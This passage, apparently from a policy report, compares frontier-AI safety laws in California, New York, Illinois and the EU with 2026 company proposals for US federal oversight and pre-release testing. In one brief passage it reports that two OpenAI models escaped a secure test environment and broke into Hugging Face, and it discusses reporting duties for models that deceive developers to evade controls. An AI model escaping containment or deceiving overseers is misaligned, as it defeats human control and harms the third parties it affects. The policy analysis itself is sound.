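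| Subject | Before the September amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature only, on a state department's advice |
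| Incidents to report | Wider definitions | Most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

Most of the bill's opponents were trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. OpenAI also lobbied against it. In August 2025, the company warned Newsom in a public letter that early-stage companies often could not afford to comply, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

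These groups did not get everything they wanted. After the amendments, three of the trade associations still asked for 60 days to correct violations without a penalty, but the final law does not include this period. They objected to whistleblower rules for a single industry, but the rules stayed in the law. They also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, but Wiener had just raised the revenue threshold fivefold. That change fits OpenAI's stated worry about small companies better than it fits the trade associations' position.

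Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments, but it too wanted changes. It asked for more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The amendments had just taken a similar power away from the Attorney General. The committee's list therefore shows the industry's general influence much more clearly than any one frontier developer's.

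ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company which finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. However, a company must comply with its own framework, so if it promises there to reduce such a risk and does not, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The company still chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

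SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations may leave out important models. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above it in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. By those outside estimates, the law would cover only two developers. Anthropic had called the threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it could miss some powerful models.

### New York follows California, and Illinois adds audits

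New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finalized SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with amendments that brought it much closer to the California law. According to CSIS, earlier versions prohibited the release of high-risk models, required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The signed law contains none of these provisions. The version that the California committee compared with SB 53 in September 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

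The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit clause to months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence". CSIS also reports fierce opposition to the clause, but attributes the wider pattern to a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills towards California's less controversial version once it had passed.

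Three changes support the explanation that New York copied California's law. New York replaced its training-cost test with California's $500 million revenue test, lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and added loss of control over a model to the risks it covers. The last two changes match California's law but make New York's stricter, so company pressure to weaken the bill does not explain them alone. Copying cannot explain why New York dropped its whistleblower clause, because California kept one. Industry pressure might explain it, but CSIS gives no reason for the deletion.

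An earlier draft would also have covered some cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). Legislators probably added this clause after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. CSIS thinks they removed it because it would have missed small, powerful models that other techniques could produce, which would explain the removal without company influence.

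Illinois's SB 315, signed by Governor JB Pritzker on July 6, 2026, follows the California and New York laws in most respects but requires a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Like the yearly audit in Anthropic's own policy, these audits check only whether a company has followed its own framework.

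California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person reporting and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine also lists these among the ways Illinois goes beyond California. The audit is therefore Illinois's more important addition.

TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Daily Herald reported that it passed the House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. The audit clause therefore survived a trade association's opposition when two leading developers supported the bill. Illinois does not show whether legislators would have kept the clause if those developers had also opposed it, and no state has yet passed such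 a clause over their objections.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU also made frameworks part of its regulation, but through a code of practice that supplements its AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it gives little detail on how to do so. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models provides that detail, and its safety and security chapter requires signatories to adopt a framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that do not sign.

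The dispute over outside evaluation was much like the American one. The final code requires third-party evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that this went beyond the AI Act, which treats outside evaluation as optional. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS describes the final clause as somewhat narrower, so the objections may have had some effect, but most of the requirement survived.

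Researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative compared company frameworks with the code in 2025 and found them closely aligned. Several frameworks are older than the code, so European drafters may have borrowed from them. But the code also covers things that companies had not volunteered in their frameworks or that US states left out, such as risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. The AI Act behind the code also applies to smaller models than SB 53 does. Its basic duties, such as technical documentation, start at 10^23 operations, and the four broader duties normally start at 10^25.

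The table compares the five texts. Where a provision changed before signature and the final figure is not shown, the table says so.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, under a binding Act |
| Framework | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required of signatories |
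| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | No provision | Protected | Protected mainly by a separate EU directive |
| Outside checks | Audit required | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Yearly audit from 2028 | Evaluation required, with exceptions |
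| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million, before amendment | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the code itself |
| Company positions | Anthropic cautiously favourable once amended; wide industry opposition | Anthropic for; OpenAI and trade groups against | Industry opposed audits | Anthropic and OpenAI for; TechNet against audits | Industry objected to outside evaluation |

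California's maximum penalties fell sharply from SB 1047 to SB 53. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat on a model that cost $100 million to train, the lowest training cost it covered. SB 53's limit is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which its full duties begin. SB 1047 also tied its largest penalties to harm that a model caused or imminently threatened, while SB 53 penalises missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework.

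### Experts, campaigners and the veto

California's expert report is the strongest alternative to company influence as an explanation for SB 53. The campaign groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a letter reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), supporters led by the Secure AI Project matched each of the bill's main parts to a recommendation in the report: the duty to publish a framework, the reports on each model, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections.

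But the experts had studied what companies were already doing. Responding to the draft report, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations "already reflect industry best practices" and cited the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. The supporters' letter also said that publishing and following a safety protocol was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made", and called the bill's requirements minimal compared with existing practice. This argument was useful to campaigners because a company can hardly call a requirement impossible if it says it already meets it. The experts and campaigners could therefore write a company's practice into a bill without taking instructions from the company.

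Cuéllar's later career has added to the impression of closeness. He joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and became the company's chief global affairs officer later that year. Both appointments came after the report, so they are not evidence that Anthropic influenced it.

Where the experts and the industry disagreed, neither side got everything it wanted. The experts stressed independent evaluation, and the original audit clause followed their advice, but Wiener removed it to address industry opposition. On whistleblowers, the experts wanted broad protection, while the trade associations wanted no special rules. The final law protects employees but not contractors, so it leaves out many of the outside testers who might find a problem.

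Newsom's veto could explain the narrowing without any direct company influence, since Wiener had lost one bill and had good reason to write a milder one. But the reasons Newsom gave do not match the changes well. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 is also limited to them. He had also written that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but the amendments cut the maximum penalty by 90%. Wiener may still have feared a second veto for reasons Newsom never stated, including industry pressure on the governor, but the published documents do not show whether he did.

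A small group of people who worked on several of the texts also contributed to the coevolution that CSIS describes. Bengio supported SB 1047 and later helped lead work on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on most of the same drafts. The 10^26 threshold in the US laws came from Biden's executive order, not from a company framework.

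The evidence of company influence is strongest for the framework itself. Companies published frameworks first, California's legislature cited their practice, and the experts who recommended frameworks had also drawn on it. There is also good evidence that industry opposition got audits removed and penalties reduced in California, and weaker evidence that it did so in New York. Incident reporting has other sources. The 72-hour deadline in SB 1047 is common in rules on data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure, and the California experts proposed a system that combined compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Whistleblower protection already existed in general employment law, and SB 1047 included it in 2024, before Anthropic put it in a model transparency law that it offered to legislators during the debates over the later bills.

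### Companies write for the law

After SB 53 passed, state law began to influence company frameworks. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework explaining how it would meet the new law. According to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), Anthropic was the first major company to publish such a plan. The document is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had been revising since 2023. OpenAI has a similar document, the Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

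Anthropic said it endorsed SB 53 because developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks, and it praised the flexibility the law leaves them. Wu quotes the company as saying that transparency commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly". This is true of promises in documents the law covers, because a company that breaks one risks a penalty and a company that changes one must publish an explanation.

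The same rule gives companies a reason to be careful about what they put in that document. Breaking a firm promise in a legal framework can lead to a fine, while missing an ambitious goal in a separate voluntary policy may carry no penalty. With two documents, a company can keep the legal one short and cautious and put plans it may want to change in the other. This does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI separated their documents for that purpose. Companies also have an ordinary reason to separate them, since a legal document has to address ten set subjects and a company's own policy does not. But readers now have to check which document contains a promise to know whether the state can enforce it.

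### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law meant that a dispute over whether the company had followed its Preparedness Framework could now have legal consequences. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model with a "High" cybersecurity rating without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required.

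OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It still read the safeguards as applying only to models that can also work on their own for long periods. Its indirect tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal safety advisers agreed.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one fell short on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also wrote in its safety report that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was applying the rating as a precaution. That could support an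 argument that the model never formally triggered the rule, although OpenAI based its public defence on autonomy.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, so an honest misreading of its own rules might not protect OpenAI. It could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. A court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document the law required OpenAI to follow. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so the Midas Project cannot sue.

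The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February 2026 that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

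### OpenAI asks California for more

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. The changes would make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A month before, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported one expert's view that the new duties could burden smaller rivals but might be necessary.

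The request concerns a gap in SB 53 that the September 2025 amendments had widened. Under the law, a developer must report loss of control of a model or theft of its weights as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have no duty to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if it injured nobody and did not meet the criteria for deception.

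## June and July 2026: the companies' plans for a US federal law

None of the state laws signed by July 2026 lets a public agency test a frontier model before release or stop the release. In June, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a blueprint for a US federal law on frontier AI. All three blueprints went beyond the state laws in at least one respect. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published his own proposal in July. On August 10, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published the main case against pre-release review.

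The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security in the same week that OpenAI published its blueprint. At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act.

### OpenAI: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) is based on what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which states work out common rules first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. The federal law would include the main duties from the California, New York and Illinois laws, such as published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor for a yearly, largely procedural audit of their frameworks and internal controls.

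The new element in OpenAI's plan is a compulsory test before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests frontier models, works with companies under voluntary agreements. OpenAI wants Congress to make it a permanent institution with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend changes.

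CAISI could not enforce its recommendations. OpenAI writes that CAISI's role should be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. CAISI would also have a legal deadline, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The deadline protects companies from agency delays they didn't cause, but it also weakens the test most when CAISI is busiest. Khan (2026) marked up the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, under OpenAI's own title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan objects that an overloaded regulator would in effect grant permission automatically, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. The draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan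 expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

Another of OpenAI's proposals would reduce the effect of a missed deadline. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government customers would have a reason to wait for a result even when the law no longer required it, though the incentive would be weak for a company that sold mainly to consumers.

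OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify private assessors, who would periodically examine developers above certain capability thresholds. The assessors would look at models that companies use only internally and at recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan points out that CAISI would develop the measurements with the companies it was measuring, which would give those companies influence over what counts as dangerous. Khan also asks why the government needs a private assessment industry when there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for officials to assess directly.

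OpenAI's blueprint would cover "the most capable frontier models" but gives no compute threshold or revenue figure to define them. It calls for "enforceable consequences" for companies that break the rules, without specifying penalty amounts. It also opposes blanket legal immunity for severe harms but doesn't say what standard of care a court should apply.

SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House's executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI preferred the civilian scientists at CAISI.

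### Could preemption come before the federal system works?

In return for the national framework, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their power over matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

Khan's main objection is that if Congress ended state laws and created the federal system at the same time, the state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked. Congress can end state laws with one clause, on whatever date it chooses, but the federal system needs testing methods, legal definitions and qualified auditors, which could take years to produce.

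OpenAI partly anticipates this by recommending preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". A framework could be "in place" when the president signs it or when it begins to function. Under OpenAI's schedule these dates differ, because compulsory testing waits until CAISI is ready. OpenAI does not propose a way to decide when the framework is in place.

If the state laws lapsed before federal duties took effect, the public would lose the protection of duties that already bind companies, such as publishing a framework and reporting serious incidents. It would not lose any state testing if CAISI started slowly, because no state tests frontier models. Congress could prevent the gap by copying the existing duties into federal law and having them take effect the day the state versions lapsed. Khan accepts that Congress could take over SB 53's definitions and penalties where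 the requirements overlap. A federal office would still have to be ready to enforce them, because California's Attorney General no longer could.

The danger is greater if Congress leaves the details to an agency. In 2022 it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Khan notes that four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported. If a federal AI law displaced California's incident-reporting rule at once and left its replacement to a similar process, developers could go years without a binding duty to report. A federal law could also cancel Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, while officials were still writing the common audit standards that OpenAI wants.

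The objection therefore shows that OpenAI's plan has a gap, but Congress could close it by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applied. A state that later wanted to go further, for instance by giving its own agency the power to block releases, would still have lost the authority to do so under OpenAI's plan, even if CAISI turned out to be weak.

OpenAI also wants states to limit themselves before any federal law exists. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, Lehane (2026), then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urges states to pass laws that mirror one another and so create a "de facto national standard". The essential elements are a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane includes whistleblower protection among the federal requirements but not in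 this list. Lehane warns states against "mission creep" into national security decisions and highly technical reviews. A state that followed this advice would leave pre-release testing to a federal system that Congress had not yet created.

Lehane called the Obernolte–Trahan draft "a productive step forward" and supported many of its provisions, without endorsing all of it.

### Anthropic: a power to block, with conditions

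Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The financial test exempts small companies and university groups, but its spending criterion covers companies that invest heavily before they earn much. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

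Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the first three worse. They would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, and a system card with each significant new model. The risk reports would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, if these were substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

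Companies would have 15 days to report a critical incident. Any theft of model weights would count as one, which is stricter than California's SB 53, but loss of control would count only if it killed or injured someone. Whistleblower protection would also cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

Anthropic's plan includes a more substantive outside check than OpenAI's yearly audit, which is mainly procedural. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. In a published review, the evaluator would then say whether it agreed with the company's risk estimate and whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. Khan had criticised OpenAI's plan because its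 auditors would not check what a company chose to leave out of its public reports.

An evaluator that wants repeat business may be too lenient with its client. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to companies at random, especially when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could also pay evaluators, so that none depended on one developer. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations itself.

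#### How the blocking procedure would work

Anthropic sets out its release-blocking power as a range of options for legislators. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Review.** An agency reads the company's system cards and risk reports and the independent evaluator's findings.
2. **Violation.** The agency looks for one of four problems. The company has not completed or published a required document; the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards active.
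3. **Remedy.** The agency can seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the company corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already released.

Anthropic then offers three ways to restrain the agency. Legislators could require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe is imminent. They could allow it to act only on the four listed violations, and not on its own assessment of risk. They could also require it to treat comparable models alike and give companies a fast appeal. Anthropic says legislators can combine these options.

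The second restraint would matter most. Government scientists might test a model and conclude that it was dangerous, while the company and its evaluator both judged the risk acceptable. The agency could not act if the paperwork was complete and the evaluator was qualified. Because the evaluator or the company would decide whether the risk was acceptable, the rules on evaluators' independence are very important to the plan.

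The procedure also does not require an evaluator to finish a review before each release, although the phrase "release-blocking power" suggests that it would. The evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, and the company publishes a system card when it releases a model. A developer could therefore launch a new model between reviews, and the agency would respond afterwards.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release "immediately, from Day 1". In its framework, Anthropic writes more tentatively that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice as models advance and evaluators gain experience. Anthropic's procedure also does not require approval for each new model, whereas aircraft makers need approval for a new design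 before airlines can fly it.

On June 12, two days after it published the framework, Anthropic said it had cut access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because the US government had ordered it to block foreign nationals on national security grounds (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without any established rules or procedure. The episode supports Anthropic's case for defined grounds for intervention and a right of appeal. It also shows that the government could already restrict a released model without the new law.

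#### Fines and state law under Anthropic's plan

Anthropic wants fines to rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, but does not propose a percentage. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $5 million, five times California's $1 million maximum for a single violation. The largest technology companies would pay more than a billion dollars at the same rate, while a fixed maximum like California's would be trivial for them.

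Anthropic's terms for preemption are much stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic says Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, the federal law should displace state rules only on the specific functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Courts would resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says preemption should be "surgical".

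These terms make a weak federal replacement less likely, but they do not fully solve Khan's timing problem. The condition depends on the content of the law Congress enacts, and even a strong law can take effect slowly. Under Anthropic's own plan, independent evaluation could begin as late as six months after enactment. It is also unclear how strong a federal law must be to justify preemption. Anthropic offers several options for the power to block releases, so a company and a state could disagree about whether a law with a mild version of that power was strong enough.

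### Google: an industry body that starts with paperwork

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on June 25, 2026, gives the main role to FARO, the frontier AI regulatory organization. Under this form of supervised self-regulation, the industry would fund FARO and a federal agency would hold a final veto over it. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments as possible supervisors. FARO is modeled partly on FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, and on the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid.

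FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google does not say which group would have the majority. Industry money would let FARO pay market salaries, which would address the hiring problem Khan identified at CAISI. Some staff would hold security clearances so they could work with classified information.

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google considers compute thresholds a poor measure of risk, but would set one at 10^26 operations at first. FARO or a federal standards institute would then replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That test does not include loss of control, which OpenAI and Anthropic both cover. By the outside estimates that CSIS cited in May 2026, only xAI and OpenAI had trained models above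 the starting threshold, so Google itself might not have qualified for membership.

The early duties would be light. Each developer would publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and used appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. FARO would not test the model before release. Developers would also give the US government early access to models with advanced abilities in sensitive areas of national security.

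Developers would also undergo a yearly procedural audit, with three protections for the company. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, such as model cards. The company could respond to their findings and present a plan to fix problems before the report became final. The final report would go to FARO in confidence.

Google's argument for some secrecy is reasonable, since an audit may describe security weaknesses that attackers could use. But if the whole report is confidential, the public cannot even learn that a company broke its own rules. A published summary without technical details would protect the same secrets. Letting the company respond before the report is final could help it correct real problems sooner, but could also allow it to negotiate over how the auditor describes them.

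In a later, stricter stage, after FARO has adopted substantive standards, developers "could be required" to submit their models to independent auditors, who would check them against those standards. Google sets no date for this stage, and until it begins, each developer writes the rules that its auditor applies.

The white paper is also unclear about how binding the first stage would be. Google says the bodies it wants to copy "write and enforce binding rules on their members". But Walker (2026) refers to "independent, voluntary audits" in the paper's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google names no fine for a false attestation and does not say whether FARO could stop a release. On state law, it says only that the federal government should ultimately lead on national security. Pielemeier and colleagues found no explicit position on preemption.

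### Hassabis: from a voluntary review to a condition of sale

On July 14, Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that would test the models themselves. The design resembles FARO in its funding and federal oversight but relies much less on audits of a company's own process. Hassabis signed the essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind and left that post in August, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

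The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier-class. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, while weaker models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

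The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help write the first ones, but Hassabis wants the body to build its own secret tests later. A company that knows the questions in advance can train its model to do well on them without making the model safer.

In the second stage the review would become compulsory. Once the body had shown that its tests were "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests met that standard. An industry-funded body could not make the tests compulsory by itself, so Congress or a federal agency would probably have to act. The companies whose models had to pass the tests would also be funding the body that recommended the requirement.

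In an interview with Axios, Hassabis said that most of the board's members should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. He hoped the body could begin work before the end of the year.

The rule would be hardest to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government could bar American cloud companies from hosting a foreign model that failed the tests, but it could not easily stop people from downloading the weights from abroad and running them on their own computers. Hassabis warned that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities.

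Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box, two technology companies, had endorsed the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI also praised it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. The companies that supported the essay could still oppose its second stage, in which Congress would make the voluntary review compulsory.

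### Meta's case against waiting

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that pre-release review could endanger the country it is meant to protect. AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, he writes, and customers always want the most advanced model at a given price, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A policy that slowed American releases by a month could give away much of that lead. He considers falling behind a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than almost any specific danger from AI.

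He proposes instead that companies involve the government earlier, by lending it staff and sharing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Officials could use these to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model became public. *Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presents this as a more flexible alternative to federal screening that could last up to a month.

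Zuckerberg's argument has some force, since a full 30-day delay would use up half of a two-month lead. But the loss would not grow with each release, because a company can train its next model while reviewers examine the current one. Competitors that learn by studying a released model would also have to wait longer. If a company already spends a month on its own final tests, an outside review could run at the same time and add little delay. The argument is strongest for sales outside the United States, where a foreign rival might face no review.

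Checkpoints would give defenders more time to prepare than a review at the end would. They cannot fully replace that review, because an unfinished model may lack the later training and safeguards that determine how the released version behaves. This is why OpenAI wants CAISI to test those safeguards. The government could use both methods. Zuckerberg objects mainly to the fixed waiting period, and he accepts that taking extra time to reduce new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead.

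The argument about delay rests on a different theory of safety. Zuckerberg believes that people and institutions with competing AI systems will keep one another in check, and that the greatest danger comes from a few companies or officials controlling the best models. If everyone has a strong cybersecurity model, he argues, defenders will use it to repair the systems that attackers would otherwise exploit. This argument is more persuasive for software, which defenders can patch quickly, than for biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. For biology, he proposes controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. He would restrict models further if harmful cases began to appear, but the first case could be a catastrophe if it caused a pandemic.

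Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg encourages other companies to do the same and thinks an industry-wide version would help. The directors could check management, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a controlling founder can usually replace directors. Frazier recalls two earlier attempts by the company to share power. Meta gave users a vote on some policies in 2009 but later ended the scheme, and its Oversight Board for content decisions has, in Frazier's view, largely fallen short of expectations.

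### Who may stop a release

The five proposals differ in detail as follows. "Not stated" means that the company or executive took no position in the document.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Hassabis | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the "most capable" models; no figure | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Over 10^26 operations at first, then a capability test | Any developer whose model reaches set benchmark scores | Frontier developers, undefined |
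| Who tests | CAISI, once it has the capacity | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer; later also outside auditors | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The developer; the government reviews checkpoints |
| Who sees the results | The public, through the developer | The public, through the developer and evaluator | FARO, for audit reports | Not stated | Not stated |
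| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | An agency or court, on four grounds | Not stated | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | The company's directors |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", no amounts | Fines linked to worldwide revenue; bans on further releases | Not stated | No access to the US market, in the second stage | None |
| State law | Preempted once a federal framework is "in place" | Preempted only by an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | Federal lead on national security | Not stated | Not stated |

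The proposals have more in common than the companies' public quarrels might suggest. All focus on a small number of advanced models and leave ordinary uses of AI to other rules. All would let someone outside the company examine those models and would give the federal government some role in the examination. Even Meta, which rejects a fixed review period, would hand over its models earlier than the others propose.

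The companies agree less about what should happen when an examination goes badly. OpenAI's plan for the United States denies CAISI the power to limit access to systems judged too dangerous, although Axios wrote in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted bodies with that power. OpenAI's June blueprint explicitly addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Pielemeier and colleagues said in their November comparison that OpenAI had not addressed this, but they relied on its later policy agenda and Lehane's essay.

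OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with its principle that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", because a single company could still go ahead with a release that CAISI had warned against. Khan sees a legitimate reason for this design, because it avoids making one government office the censor of a new technology. But neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

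To address the fear of censorship, Anthropic proposes narrow grounds for intervention and access to the courts, while Hassabis proposes technical tests run by a largely independent board. Of the five proposals, only Anthropic's would from the start let a public authority stop a release, and only if Congress chose that option from those Anthropic offers.

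## One model release under company plans and under government rules

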